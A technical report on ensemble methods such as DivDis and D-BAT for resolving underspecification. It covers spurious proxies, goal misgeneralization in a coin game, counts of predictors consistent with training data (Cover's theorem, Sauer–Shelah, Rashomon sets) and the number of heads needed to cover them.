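# Whether a finite set of diverse predictors contains the intended one

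## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a predictor until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. More than one rule often fits those examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels whose training pictures show every cow on grass and every camel on sand. A predictor that looks at the animal and one that looks at the ground both label every training picture correctly. They disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert, but the training data include none.

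The intended hypothesis is the rule that the designers meant the labels to express, on new inputs as well as old. The background is a proxy, a feature that matches the intended one on the training data but can differ from it on other data. Proxies also occur in real data. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it, so a classifier can do well by detecting drains. When Lee and colleagues trained a standard classifier on these images, it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it about 90 percent of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and about 72 percent of the time if the sick patient had no drain and still needed the diagnosis.

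The same thing happens to systems that learn by reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent on levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), a level fails to distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such levels never penalises optimal pursuit of the proxy, however long the training lasts.

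More varied training data addresses the problem directly, and a small amount can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But someone has to produce cases that distinguish the intended predictor from the others, and label or reward them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption for their own method. The method that Lee, Yao and Finn propose needs only unlabelled new inputs and, at the end, a few labels or some other hint about which predictor is intended.

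### Train several predictors, then pick one

Their method, DivDis, has two stages. The first trains an ensemble, a finite set of $K$ predictors that all learn from the same labelled data. Each predictor is called a head. In DivDis, a head is a small output layer on a network that all the heads share; in other methods, it is a separate network. Every head must fit the training labels, and training also pushes the heads to give different outputs on the target data. The target data are unlabelled inputs from a different mix than the training inputs, and they include some cows on sand.

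The second stage selects one head. Designers can label the target inputs on which the heads differ most, label a random sample of target inputs, or use no target labels and inspect which region of a training image drives each head's output. In the cow and camel example, labeling one image of a cow in the desert is enough to select a head.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the scheme to the coin game. Their algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. An agent trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels with random coin positions, compared with 59.1 percent for the ordinary agent and 55.5 percent for a crude policy of moving right. Because the algorithm is proprietary, the experiment is better evidence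 about choosing the right candidate once it is in the set than about how to get it into the set.

Selection is cheap, at least in the number of heads. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2K - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random target labels suffice to find the best of $K$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in target error between the best head and the runner-up. With a gap of 30 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula asks for 98 labels for two heads and 175 for sixty-four. Extra heads can shrink $\Delta$ and so raise the count, though confusing two heads of nearly equal error does little harm. Labelling the inputs where the heads differ most is cheaper still: 16 labels were enough to find the better of two heads in their experiments, and on one image task a single label did it.

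The bound guarantees only the best of the $K$ heads in the ensemble, which is still bad if all of them are. The ensemble must therefore contain the intended hypothesis before a selector can choose it. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023; OOD stands for "out-of-distribution") states that the second stage cannot make up for the absence of the intended hypothesis, because it chooses only from the heads the first stage supplied. The paper calls the first stage the most critical one, and its analysis assumes a perfect selector and considers only how good the best head is.

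### The predictors that fit the data

Version-space algorithms, an older family of learning algorithms, avoid the containment problem by starting with every hypothesis in a predefined space and deleting only those that contradict an example. They never delete the intended hypothesis if the space includes it and the labels are correct. Neural networks can represent far too many functions to list this way, so a finite ensemble has to stand in for the full list.

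What it stands in for is the consistent set. Let $F$ be the class of predictors that the model can represent, $p$ the distribution that the training data come from, and $L_p(f)$ the expected error of a predictor $f$ on that distribution. For a small tolerance $\tau \ge 0$, the set is

$$F^{\tau} = \{\, f \in F : L_p(f) \le \tau \,\}.$$

Lee and colleagues write the tolerance as $\varepsilon$ and call this the $\varepsilon$-optimal set. This report uses $\tau$ because $\varepsilon$ later denotes a distance. They define the set by expected error, so a network that has merely memorised its training examples does not qualify. In practice, one checks expected error on held-out examples from the same source. More data from that source cannot distinguish the members, because for small $\tau$ they all give nearly the same outputs on it.

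Comparing whole functions is impractical, so Lee and colleagues reduce the set by counting two members as one if they give the same output on every target input. Suppose the target data were two pictures, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. Any predictor must give one of four pairs of outputs. A predictor that goes by the animal outputs "cow, camel", one that goes by the ground outputs "camel, cow", and the other two pairs repeat one label. The reduced set therefore has at most four members, even though there are infinitely many networks. With realistic target data the reduced set is also finite, though it can be huge.

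Under this reduction, a head counts as the intended hypothesis if it matches that hypothesis on all the target inputs, however it behaves on kinds of input that the target data leave out. Any claim that the set contains the intended hypothesis is therefore limited by what the target data cover.

### Two ways to make heads disagree

DivDis trains all its heads at once, by minimising

$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

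The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{xent}}$ penalises a head for assigning low probability to the correct label of a training example, and keeps the heads in or near the consistent set. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the other terms, which depend on the target data alone. The middle term is the mutual information between the outputs of two heads:

$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\, p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i)\, p(\hat y_j) \,\big).$$

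Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The left argument is the frequency of each pair of outputs across the target data, and the right argument is the frequency each pair would have if the two heads' outputs were independent. The term is zero when one head's output on a target input gives no information about the other's.

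A head could achieve this independence trivially by fitting the training pictures and outputting "cow" for every target picture, because a constant is independent of everything. The last term, $L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, discourages this by penalizing a head when the proportions of labels it outputs across the target data differ from the expected proportions $p(y)$. Designers can take $p(y)$ from the training labels if they expect the target data to have a similar balance.

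Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first head, $h_1$, comes from ordinary training. With two classes, 0 and 1, the second head minimises

$$L_{\text{train}}(h_2) + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ -\log\big( p_1(0|x)\,p_2(1|x) + p_1(1|x)\,p_2(0|x) \big) \Big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the target data, $p_1(0|x)$ is the probability that $h_1$ assigns to class 0, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of disagreement against fit. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the heads would name different classes if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both heads give 90 percent to the same class, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty about 1.7. If they give 90 percent to opposite classes, it is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.2. Each later head pays the same kind of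 penalty for agreeing with any of the earlier ones.

A worst-case bound motivates D-BAT. Without target labels, nobody can measure the error of $h_1$ on the target data. But if some consistent predictor is correct on that data, the error cannot exceed the largest disagreement between $h_1$ and any consistent predictor. Training $h_2$ is a search for the consistent predictor that disagrees most with $h_1$. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the two heads together. They found that this was unstable and tended to produce more complicated predictors. In a small test, it did not find the simple predictor that ordinary training finds, which they wanted to keep because nobody knows in advance that it is wrong.

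DivDis could also have required total opposition between heads. Lee and colleagues decided against it because of what they call an "adversary", a head that outputs the exact opposite of another on every target input. The two heads disagree as much as possible, yet both depend on the same feature. A head that classifies pictures by the ground, and reverses its output whenever a picture comes from the target data, adds no new idea of what the labels mean. Requiring independence rules out this pair because each head's output determines the other's, which makes their mutual information as high as it can be. This is a practical concern, since Pagliardini and colleagues concede that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when telling target inputs from training inputs is easier than learning a new feature.

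They have their own objection to mutual information. Suppose the target data contain only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal rule and the ground rule then contradict each other on every picture, so DivDis penalises the pair its designers hoped to find. If the target data contain all four combinations in equal numbers, the two rules agree on half the pictures and are independent, so DivDis favours the pair. Neither objective is right in general, and the choice between them depends on the mix of animals and backgrounds in the target data, which designers without labels may not know.

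### What "contains" can mean

Let $f^*$ be the intended hypothesis, $f_1, \dots, f_K$ the heads, and $d(f, g)$ the disagreement between two predictors, which is the share of target inputs on which their outputs differ. An ensemble can contain $f^*$ in three senses, which have different consequences.

Exact containment means that some head agrees with $f^*$ on every target input, so $d(f_k, f^*) = 0$ for some $k$. Benoit and colleagues state their warning about selection in terms of exact containment. This is a strict standard for a trained network, because a head fails it with one wrong output among thousands of target inputs.

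Containment to within $\varepsilon$ is a weaker condition, requiring only that $\min_k d(f_k, f^*) \le \varepsilon$. Any disagreement with the intended hypothesis is an error, so a perfect selector then returns a head that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues use this sense when they describe heads spread through the consistent set so that the unknown target function lies near one of them. Nobody knows which member of that set is $f^*$, so a guarantee based on the training labels alone requires some head within $\varepsilon$ of every member, which is full coverage to within $\varepsilon$. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the training points filled two opposite quadrants of a plane, and the boundaries of twenty linear heads fanned out across the range of lines that separate them. A line between two neighbouring heads equals neither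 but is close to both. Lee and colleagues write that the heads "span" the set of consistent classifiers, which is a different claim in the usual mathematical sense of the word.

In that usual sense, the span contains $f^*$ if some weights $w_k$ satisfy $\sum_k w_k f_k(x) = f^*(x)$ on the target data, where the heads' outputs are now numbers such as scores or probabilities. The second stage must then find weights rather than pick one head. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, weight each head in proportion to $\exp(-\text{loss})$, where the loss is its total error on a few labelled examples from the new setting. These weights are positive and sum to one, so they can produce only weighted averages of the heads, a smaller set than the full span. They note that reweighting cannot recover a target outside the span, which is a weaker form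 of the limit on selection.

Averaging is the special case in which all the weights are equal, and it needs no labels. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, use it for image classifiers that adapt to unlabelled test data. They first ran an existing method five times with different random seeds. The runs reached almost the same value of the objective, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent. They therefore adapt several copies of part of the network, make the copies differ from one another, and average the predictions. Averaging can also dilute the predictions of a good head. In the coin game, Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent that maximised the mean of the two candidate rewards without any human choice. It got the coin in 65.4 percent of levels, which was more than the ordinary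 agent but less than the 71.7 percent achieved by picking the right candidate.

Exact containment implies containment to within $\varepsilon$. It also implies containment in the span, since all the weight can go on the matching head. Neither of these looser kinds implies the other. A head may be wrong on only 1 percent of the target data while $f^*$ is still outside the span. A weighted combination can also succeed when every individual head fails, and then even a perfect selector returns a wrong predictor. Most experiments on these methods report the accuracy of the best head, which measures containment to within $\varepsilon$ but does not test the span.

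## How many predictors fit the same training data

The number of predictors that fit the training data depends mostly on what the model class can represent. If the class can represent every function, the training labels don't constrain predictions on new kinds of input. Each assumption about the form of the rule rules out some predictors, and a strong enough assumption can reduce an enormous number to a handful.

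### Any labelling at all

If the model class can express every labelling of the inputs, predictors that fit the training data can label $N$ target inputs in $q^N$ ways, where $q$ is the number of classes. Benoit and colleagues use this count. With two classes, ten target pictures have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible labellings, a hundred have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a thousand have about $10^{301}$.

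Here $N$ counts only inputs that the training distribution never produces, such as cows on sand, because the predictors in the consistent set agree on all other inputs.

The assumption is less extreme than it looks because, as Benoit and colleagues note, neural networks can fit even random labels. A network large enough to memorise random labels for the training and target inputs together can represent all $q^N$ labellings, although ordinary training favours some of them over others.

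### Rules over a few yes/no features

A much tighter assumption is that the output depends on the input only through $n$ yes/no features, each of which equals the label throughout training. There are $2^n$ possible patterns of features, but the training data contain only two of them, all "yes" and all "no". A rule may give either label to each of the other $2^n - 2$ patterns, so the number of rules that fit is

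$$2^{\,2^n - 2}.$$

The formula no longer depends on the number of target inputs. Ten thousand target pictures have $2^{10{,}000}$ labellings in the unrestricted case, but at most four with two features.

In the cow and camel example, let the first feature be "the animal is a cow" and the second "the ground is grass". The four rules are then the four possible pairs of outputs for a cow on sand and a camel on grass:

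| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | cow | camel |
| Second feature | camel | cow |
| AND (both features must say "cow") | camel | camel |
| OR (either feature is enough) | cow | cow |

The number of rules that fit the training data grows very quickly with the number of features, $n$. With three features, 64 rules fit. Only three of these follow a single feature, six are an AND or an OR of two features, and the remaining 55 depend on all three. If the intended hypothesis is a single feature, nearly all the other rules that fit combine two or more features.

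Many of the mixtures are strange. For example, one of the 64 rules outputs "yes" when exactly one feature is present, "no" when exactly two are, and "yes" when all three are. A designer might exclude such rules by requiring that changing a feature from absent to present never changes the output from "yes" to "no". Rules with this property are called monotone. The number of monotone rules on $n$ features is the Dedekind number for $n$, which is known for small $n$. The third column below subtracts two from this number because the two constant rules are monotone but do not fit the training data.

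| Features | All rules that fit | Monotone rules that fit | Single-feature rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 166 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,073,741,824 | 7,579 | 5 |

With five features, requiring monotonicity cuts the number of rules from about 1.07 billion to 7,579, which is still far more than the number of heads in a typical ensemble. Both columns also assume that we know the relevant features and that the predictor uses nothing else, which nobody can guarantee for a network that takes raw pixels as input.

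### Linear classifiers

Restricting the shape of the boundary between classes also limits the count, without anyone having to name the features. A linear classifier assigns one label on each side of a flat boundary. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a function-counting theorem that gives the exact number of ways in which such boundaries can label $N$ points in $d$ dimensions. If the boundary must pass through the origin, and no $d$ of the points lie on a common boundary of this kind, the number is

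$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For ten points in three dimensions the sum is $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$, so linear classifiers can produce $2 \times 46 = 92$ of the 1,024 labellings. Straight lines in a plane can also produce 92 labellings of ten points, provided no three points lie on the same line, because being able to shift the boundary counts as one extra dimension.

The theorem follows from adding points one at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so $C(N, d-1)$ labellings extend both ways and

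$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1).$$

Nine points in three dimensions have 74 labellings. Of these, 18 allow either label for a tenth point, so ten points have $74 + 18 = 92$ labellings.

When $N \le d$, all $2^N$ labellings are possible. When $N$ is larger than $d$, the restriction rules some of them out. In three dimensions the formula simplifies to $N^2 - N + 2$, which gives 9,902 labellings of a hundred points, compared with $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ without the restriction.

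These figures include classifiers that get the training data wrong, and removing them reduces the count further. For example, suppose the boundary is a line through the origin in the plane, and the training points fill the upper-left quadrant with one label and the lower-right quadrant with the other. Ten target points lie in the two remaining quadrants, each in a different direction from the origin. Cover's formula with $d = 2$ allows 20 labellings of those ten points when there is no training data. To fit the training data, the line must run through the two quadrants that contain no training points. As the line turns through the 90 degrees this allows, it passes the target points one by one and changes one label each time, which gives 11 labellings.

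Adding training points in the same two quadrants leaves the number at 11. In ordinary learning, more data does narrow the choice, and Cover's recursion gives the rate. If ten training points in three dimensions receive one of their 92 possible linear labellings at random, an eleventh point can still take either label in $C(10,2)/C(10,3) = 20/92$ of cases, or about 22 percent. With a hundred training points, the share is about 2 percent. This calculation lets the training labels vary over every linear split, but when a proxy matches the intended feature throughout training, whole regions of the input space have no training data.

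### Limited capacity in general

The Sauer–Shelah bound, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published separately in 1972, extends the argument to any class of two-way classifiers. It uses the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $v$, the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. On $N$ inputs, the class can produce at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{v} \binom{N}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{eN}{v}\right)^{v} \qquad (N \ge v)$$

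labellings, where $e$ is about 2.718. The consistent set is part of the class, so the bound covers it too. Straight lines in a plane have $v = 3$, and for ten points the sum is 176, which is looser than Cover's exact 92 but well below 1,024.

Limited capacity turns exponential growth in the number of labellings into polynomial growth. The unrestricted count has $N$ in the exponent, so one more target input doubles it. The Sauer–Shelah bound has $N$ only in the base and the fixed number $v$ in the exponent, so doubling the number of target inputs multiplies the bound by about $2^v$, or 8 for lines in a plane.

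For neural networks, the bound often excludes no labellings. A linear head that reads 512 numbers from a fixed network, plus an offset, can give any labelling to 513 inputs in general position, training inputs included. The VC dimension of a whole network grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. When the VC dimension exceeds the number of target inputs, the sum equals $2^N$, which is the original count.

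### Lists of near-optimal decision trees

For some simple model classes, researchers have listed the good predictors. A decision tree sorts an example through a series of yes/no questions to a leaf, which gives the label. If the depth is limited and the list of questions is fixed, the number of possible trees is finite, though huge. A tree's usual score is the share of training examples it gets wrong plus a small penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, and lower is better.

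The Rashomon set consists of all the trees whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set differs slightly from a consistent set. It is defined by the training examples rather than expected error, and even the best tree makes many mistakes on noisy data, so two members may disagree on the training data as well.

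*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first complete lists for sparse decision trees. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree if its score would exceed the limit even when every unfinished branch classified its examples as well as possible. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and a margin of 15 percent, the set contained $10^{12}$ trees on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people released from prison were arrested again.

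On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found $10^8$ trees in about 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and methods that retrained on subsets of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not good enough to belong to the set. The number of different predictors that repeated training returns can therefore be a very poor guide to the number that exist.

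Later algorithms produce the lists with less computation. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, generate the trees from best score to worst, so that a user can stop at any point. They note that ten features and a depth of four can yield more than $10^{12}$ trees, and they consider sets of more than a million impractical to analyse. Other researchers have computed exact or approximate Rashomon sets for other classes of model, including risk scores, additive models and rule sets.

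The newest counts are in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm is approximate, but it recovered more than 98 percent of the trees on average wherever a complete list was available for comparison. The paper ran it on eight datasets with a depth limit of five, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a margin of 10 percent above a tree built greedily, one split at a time. The counts ranged from 5,768 trees to about 11.9 billion, for COMPAS. In another comparison, over about forty versions of datasets, they ranged from one tree to more than $10^{15}$. A dataset of 297 heart patients gave about $3 \times 10^{14}$ trees, while a diabetes dataset of 253,680 people gave only one.

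So a large Rashomon set is common but not inevitable, and its size depends on the settings and the choice of features as well as the data. COMPAS gives about 11.9 billion trees under the settings above, but only 11,777 when the margin is 1 percent, $\lambda$ is 0.003 and the depth limit is seven. When Heile and colleagues converted the same 5,000 records of one dataset into 472 yes/no features instead of 81, the number of near-optimal trees rose from about 1 million to 85 million.

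Even the largest of these sets is a tiny fraction of its model class, so training data can exclude almost every predictor in a class and still leave billions. Heile and colleagues cite work by Semenova and colleagues in which large Rashomon sets, with a margin of 5 percentage points, made up about $10^{-37}$ percent of all the trees considered.

### Estimates for neural networks

No comparable list exists for neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so any network that fits has infinitely many slightly altered copies that also fit. Researchers either train many networks and count how many fit well, or measure how much of the space of weights such networks occupy.

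*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) trains networks repeatedly, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It then counts the networks whose accuracy is within a given margin of the best in the pool. On two simple image datasets, handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), every network qualified even for small margins. The count therefore equaled the number of networks trained, which is only a lower limit on how many qualifying networks exist. In several other cases, varying the starting weights spread the accuracies more widely, and fewer networks qualified.

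*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. The paper shows that such predictors can behave very differently once deployed, with examples from image recognition, medical prediction and language processing.

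Instead of counting predictors, one can measure the volume of weight space they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, move a trained network's weights in random directions until its outputs have changed by a set amount. They use the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. Weighting this volume by the distribution from which training draws its starting weights gives the probability that random weights land in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, where "almost the same" means a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01.

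That denominator describes the region around one network. It is not a count of rival models, because random weights outside the region almost always give a network that does not fit the training text at all. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to measuring the set of models consistent with the training data. It starts from a network with no training errors and estimates how much of the weight space at a fixed distance from that network also fits the data. This measurement is also local and does not cover solutions elsewhere in the space.

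### Arbitrary rules and near-duplicates

All the counts above give every member the same weight. Among the $2^{1000}$ labellings of a thousand target pictures, the one that follows the animal and one that matches a series of coin tosses each add one to the total. Measuring volume distinguishes between them to some extent. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that overfitted their training data and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well. A large count therefore shows that the labels allow an arbitrary rule, but not that a training procedure is likely to return one.

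Many members also differ in ways that make no difference to any prediction. A tree that outputs "yes" only when two conditions both hold can test either condition first, and a list of trees includes both versions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, reduced each tree to a minimal logical formula and counted the distinct formulas. Their average counts for four datasets were:

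| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees that predict differently |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (acceptance of shop coupons) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Between about a fifth and a twelfth of the trees remain after merging equivalent ones. The exact figures depend on the simplification method, which can give the wrong result for whether two trees are equivalent unless two conditions hold, according to *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025).

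Counting labellings of the target data rather than trees or networks removes duplicates of this kind but keeps near-duplicates, because two labellings of a thousand pictures count separately even if they differ on only one. About $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ labellings differ from the intended one on at most ten pictures. If a head produces any of these, the set contains the intended labelling to within 1 percent.

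## How many heads it takes to come close to all of them

An ensemble only needs enough heads for every consistent predictor to be close to one of them, because one head can represent all the predictors near it. If "close" means at most 10 percent disagreement, three heads are enough in one small task, while another task needs more than $10^{16}$.

### Covering and packing

The heads form a covering at distance $\varepsilon$, also called full coverage to within $\varepsilon$, if every member of the consistent set disagrees with some head on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs. The heads form a packing at distance $\varepsilon$ if they are all consistent and every two of them disagree on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs.

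A packing is easier to check than a covering, because it only requires comparing the heads with one another, while a covering also concerns predictors that nobody has trained. But a packing at distance $\varepsilon$ is also a covering at distance $\varepsilon$ if adding any other consistent predictor would break the packing, because every consistent predictor outside it must then be closer than $\varepsilon$ to some head.

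The argument requires that no other head can be added to the packing. Two heads that disagree on half the target data form a packing at 10 percent, but there may be room for millions more. Confirming that no more can be added requires searching the whole consistent set.

A large packing also means that a covering must be large. Suppose there are $M$ consistent predictors, and every two of them disagree on more than $2\varepsilon$ of the target data. Wherever two predictors disagree, a head must differ from at least one of them, so no head can be within $\varepsilon$ of both. A covering at distance $\varepsilon$ therefore needs at least $M$ heads. In *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) state closely related facts as a single "packing–covering inequality".

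### When every labelling is possible

The worst case is a model class that can label the target inputs in any way at all. With 100 target inputs and two classes, the consistent set then contains $2^{100}$ labellings. A head is within 10 percent of a labelling if the two differ on at most ten inputs, and the number of such labellings is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{100}{i} = 1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + \dots + 17{,}310{,}309{,}456{,}440 \approx 1.94 \times 10^{13}.$$

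Mathematicians call this group of labellings a ball around the head. The balls around $K$ heads contain at most $K$ times this many labellings between them, and a covering has to include all $2^{100}$. Therefore

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{2^{100}}{1.94 \times 10^{13}} \;\approx\; \frac{1.27 \times 10^{30}}{1.94 \times 10^{13}} \;\approx\; 6.5 \times 10^{16}.$$

The true number is higher because the balls overlap, but László Lovász's 1975 theorem on greedy coverings implies that about 32 times as many heads are enough.

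Allowing more disagreement reduces the number quickly. The figures below are direct calculations with the same formula, not published results.

| Disagreement allowed on 100 inputs | Heads needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 40 percent | 36 |
| 30 percent | about 25,000 |
| 20 percent | about 1.8 billion |
| 10 percent | about $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ |

In the first row, two heads are also enough, because any labelling agrees with either a given head or its exact opposite on at least half the inputs. But 50 percent agreement is no better than guessing. More target inputs make the problem harder, and with 1,000 inputs, a covering at 10 percent needs more than $10^{159}$ heads.

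Given these numbers, the training labels alone cannot guarantee that an ensemble of ordinary size includes a head near the intended labelling. The ensemble can still include one if the training procedure favours that labelling over most of the others.

### When the model class has limited capacity

If the model class has a fixed VC dimension $v$, the number of heads needed does not depend on the number of target inputs. David Haussler proved this in 1995. As Alon and colleagues state the result, $(C/\varepsilon)^v$ heads are enough to cover the class at distance $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) gives the bound $(4e^2/\varepsilon)^v$ for every distribution of inputs, where $4e^2$ is about 29.6.

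Haussler's own proof is long, but the same paper sketches a short one for a slightly weaker bound:

1. Take $M$ predictors from the class, every two of which disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, and draw $m$ inputs at random.
2. The probability that a given pair agrees on all $m$ inputs is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If $m = 2\ln M/\varepsilon$, this is at most $1/M^2$.
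3. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so some draw of $m$ inputs separates all $M$ predictors at once.
4. By the Sauer–Shelah bound, the class can label those $m$ inputs in at most $(em/v)^v$ ways, so $M \le (em/v)^v$.

Because $m$ grows with the logarithm of $M$, the last inequality limits $M$ to about $(1/\varepsilon)^v$ times a logarithmic factor. This bound does not depend on the total number of target inputs. A packing of the largest possible size is also a covering, because no other predictor can be added to it.

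The bound grows exponentially with capacity because $v$ is an exponent. Like the Sauer–Shelah bound, it gives no information about a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of target inputs.

### A quarter turn of lines

The two-dimensional task that Lee and colleagues used to test DivDis is about as easy to cover as a task can be. The target points fill a whole square, but the training points fill only its upper-left and lower-right quadrants, with one label in each. The boundaries consistent with the training data are the lines through the origin that cross the other two quadrants. Their angles span 90 degrees, from the horizontal axis to the vertical one.

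The following calculation is not from their paper. Suppose the target inputs are spread evenly in angle around the origin. Two lines that are $\theta$ degrees apart disagree in two opposite wedges of $\theta$ degrees each, which together contain a share $\theta/180$ of the inputs. The horizontal and vertical axes therefore disagree on half the target data. In terms of disagreement, the consistent set behaves like a rod of length $1/2$, and each head covers a stretch of length $\varepsilon$ on either side of itself. To cover the whole rod, $K$ heads need $2K\varepsilon \ge 1/2$, so the smallest possible worst-case disagreement is

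$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{4K}.$$

Dividing the quarter turn into $K$ equal parts and putting a head in the middle of each achieves this. The worst-case disagreement is 25 percent with one head, 12.5 percent with two, 6.25 percent with four and 1.25 percent with twenty. Three heads bring it below 10 percent. These consistent lines have VC dimension 1, so the general bound $(4e^2/\varepsilon)^v$ gives 296 heads at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bound can therefore be far from tight.

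Lee and colleagues spread their target points uniformly over the square rather than evenly in angle, but the formula still holds if the heads divide the area of the two ambiguous quadrants equally.

The twenty linear heads in Lee and colleagues' experiment fanned out over the quarter turn and included the diagonal, the line that ordinary training finds. They show this in a picture and give no covering distance, so 1.25 percent is the ideal value for twenty heads, not a measurement. When they trained two heads, both had similar boundaries for about the first 100 steps, while they were learning to fit the labels. The boundaries then moved apart, and one head became much more accurate on the target data.

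### How the penalty places the heads

Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT to spread heads through the consistent set, but spread-out heads can still leave some predictors in the set far from every head. Whether they do depends on how the penalty for agreement changes with the distance between heads.

Four heads on the quarter turn could be placed two at each end, or spaced evenly at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Each penalty below is the total over all six pairs of heads. These calculations are not from either paper.

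| | Two heads at each end | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within pairs | 0 (two pairs), 1/2 (four pairs) | 1/6 (three pairs), 1/3 (two pairs), 1/2 (one pair) |
| Total agreement | 4.0 | 4.33 |
| Total mutual information | 2.0 bits | 1.21 bits |
| Worst disagreement with the nearest head | 25 percent | 8.3 percent |

A penalty that is linear in agreement is $2 \times 1 + 4 \times \tfrac12 = 4.0$ for the first arrangement and $3 \times \tfrac56 + 2 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 = 4.33$ for the second. The first arrangement has the lower penalty, but it puts two heads at each end and leaves the middle empty. The diagonal then disagrees with every head on 25 percent of the target data, so these four heads cover the set no better than a single head on the diagonal.

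This happens because, when a head moves left, it gets closer to each head on its left by exactly as much as it gets farther from each head on its right. The total distance grows as long as there are more heads on the right than on the left, so the head keeps moving left until it reaches the end.

Mutual information behaves differently. Every line through the origin splits these target data in half, so two heads with disagreement $D$ have mutual information

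$$1 + D\log_2 D + (1-D)\log_2(1-D) \text{ bits}.$$

This is 1 bit for identical heads, 0.35 bits at $D = 1/6$, 0.08 bits at $D = 1/3$ and zero at $D = 1/2$. It falls fastest over the first few degrees of separation. Pulling two identical heads apart therefore removes more bits than moving them closer to distant heads adds, so the heads spread out, as the twenty lines did in the experiment.

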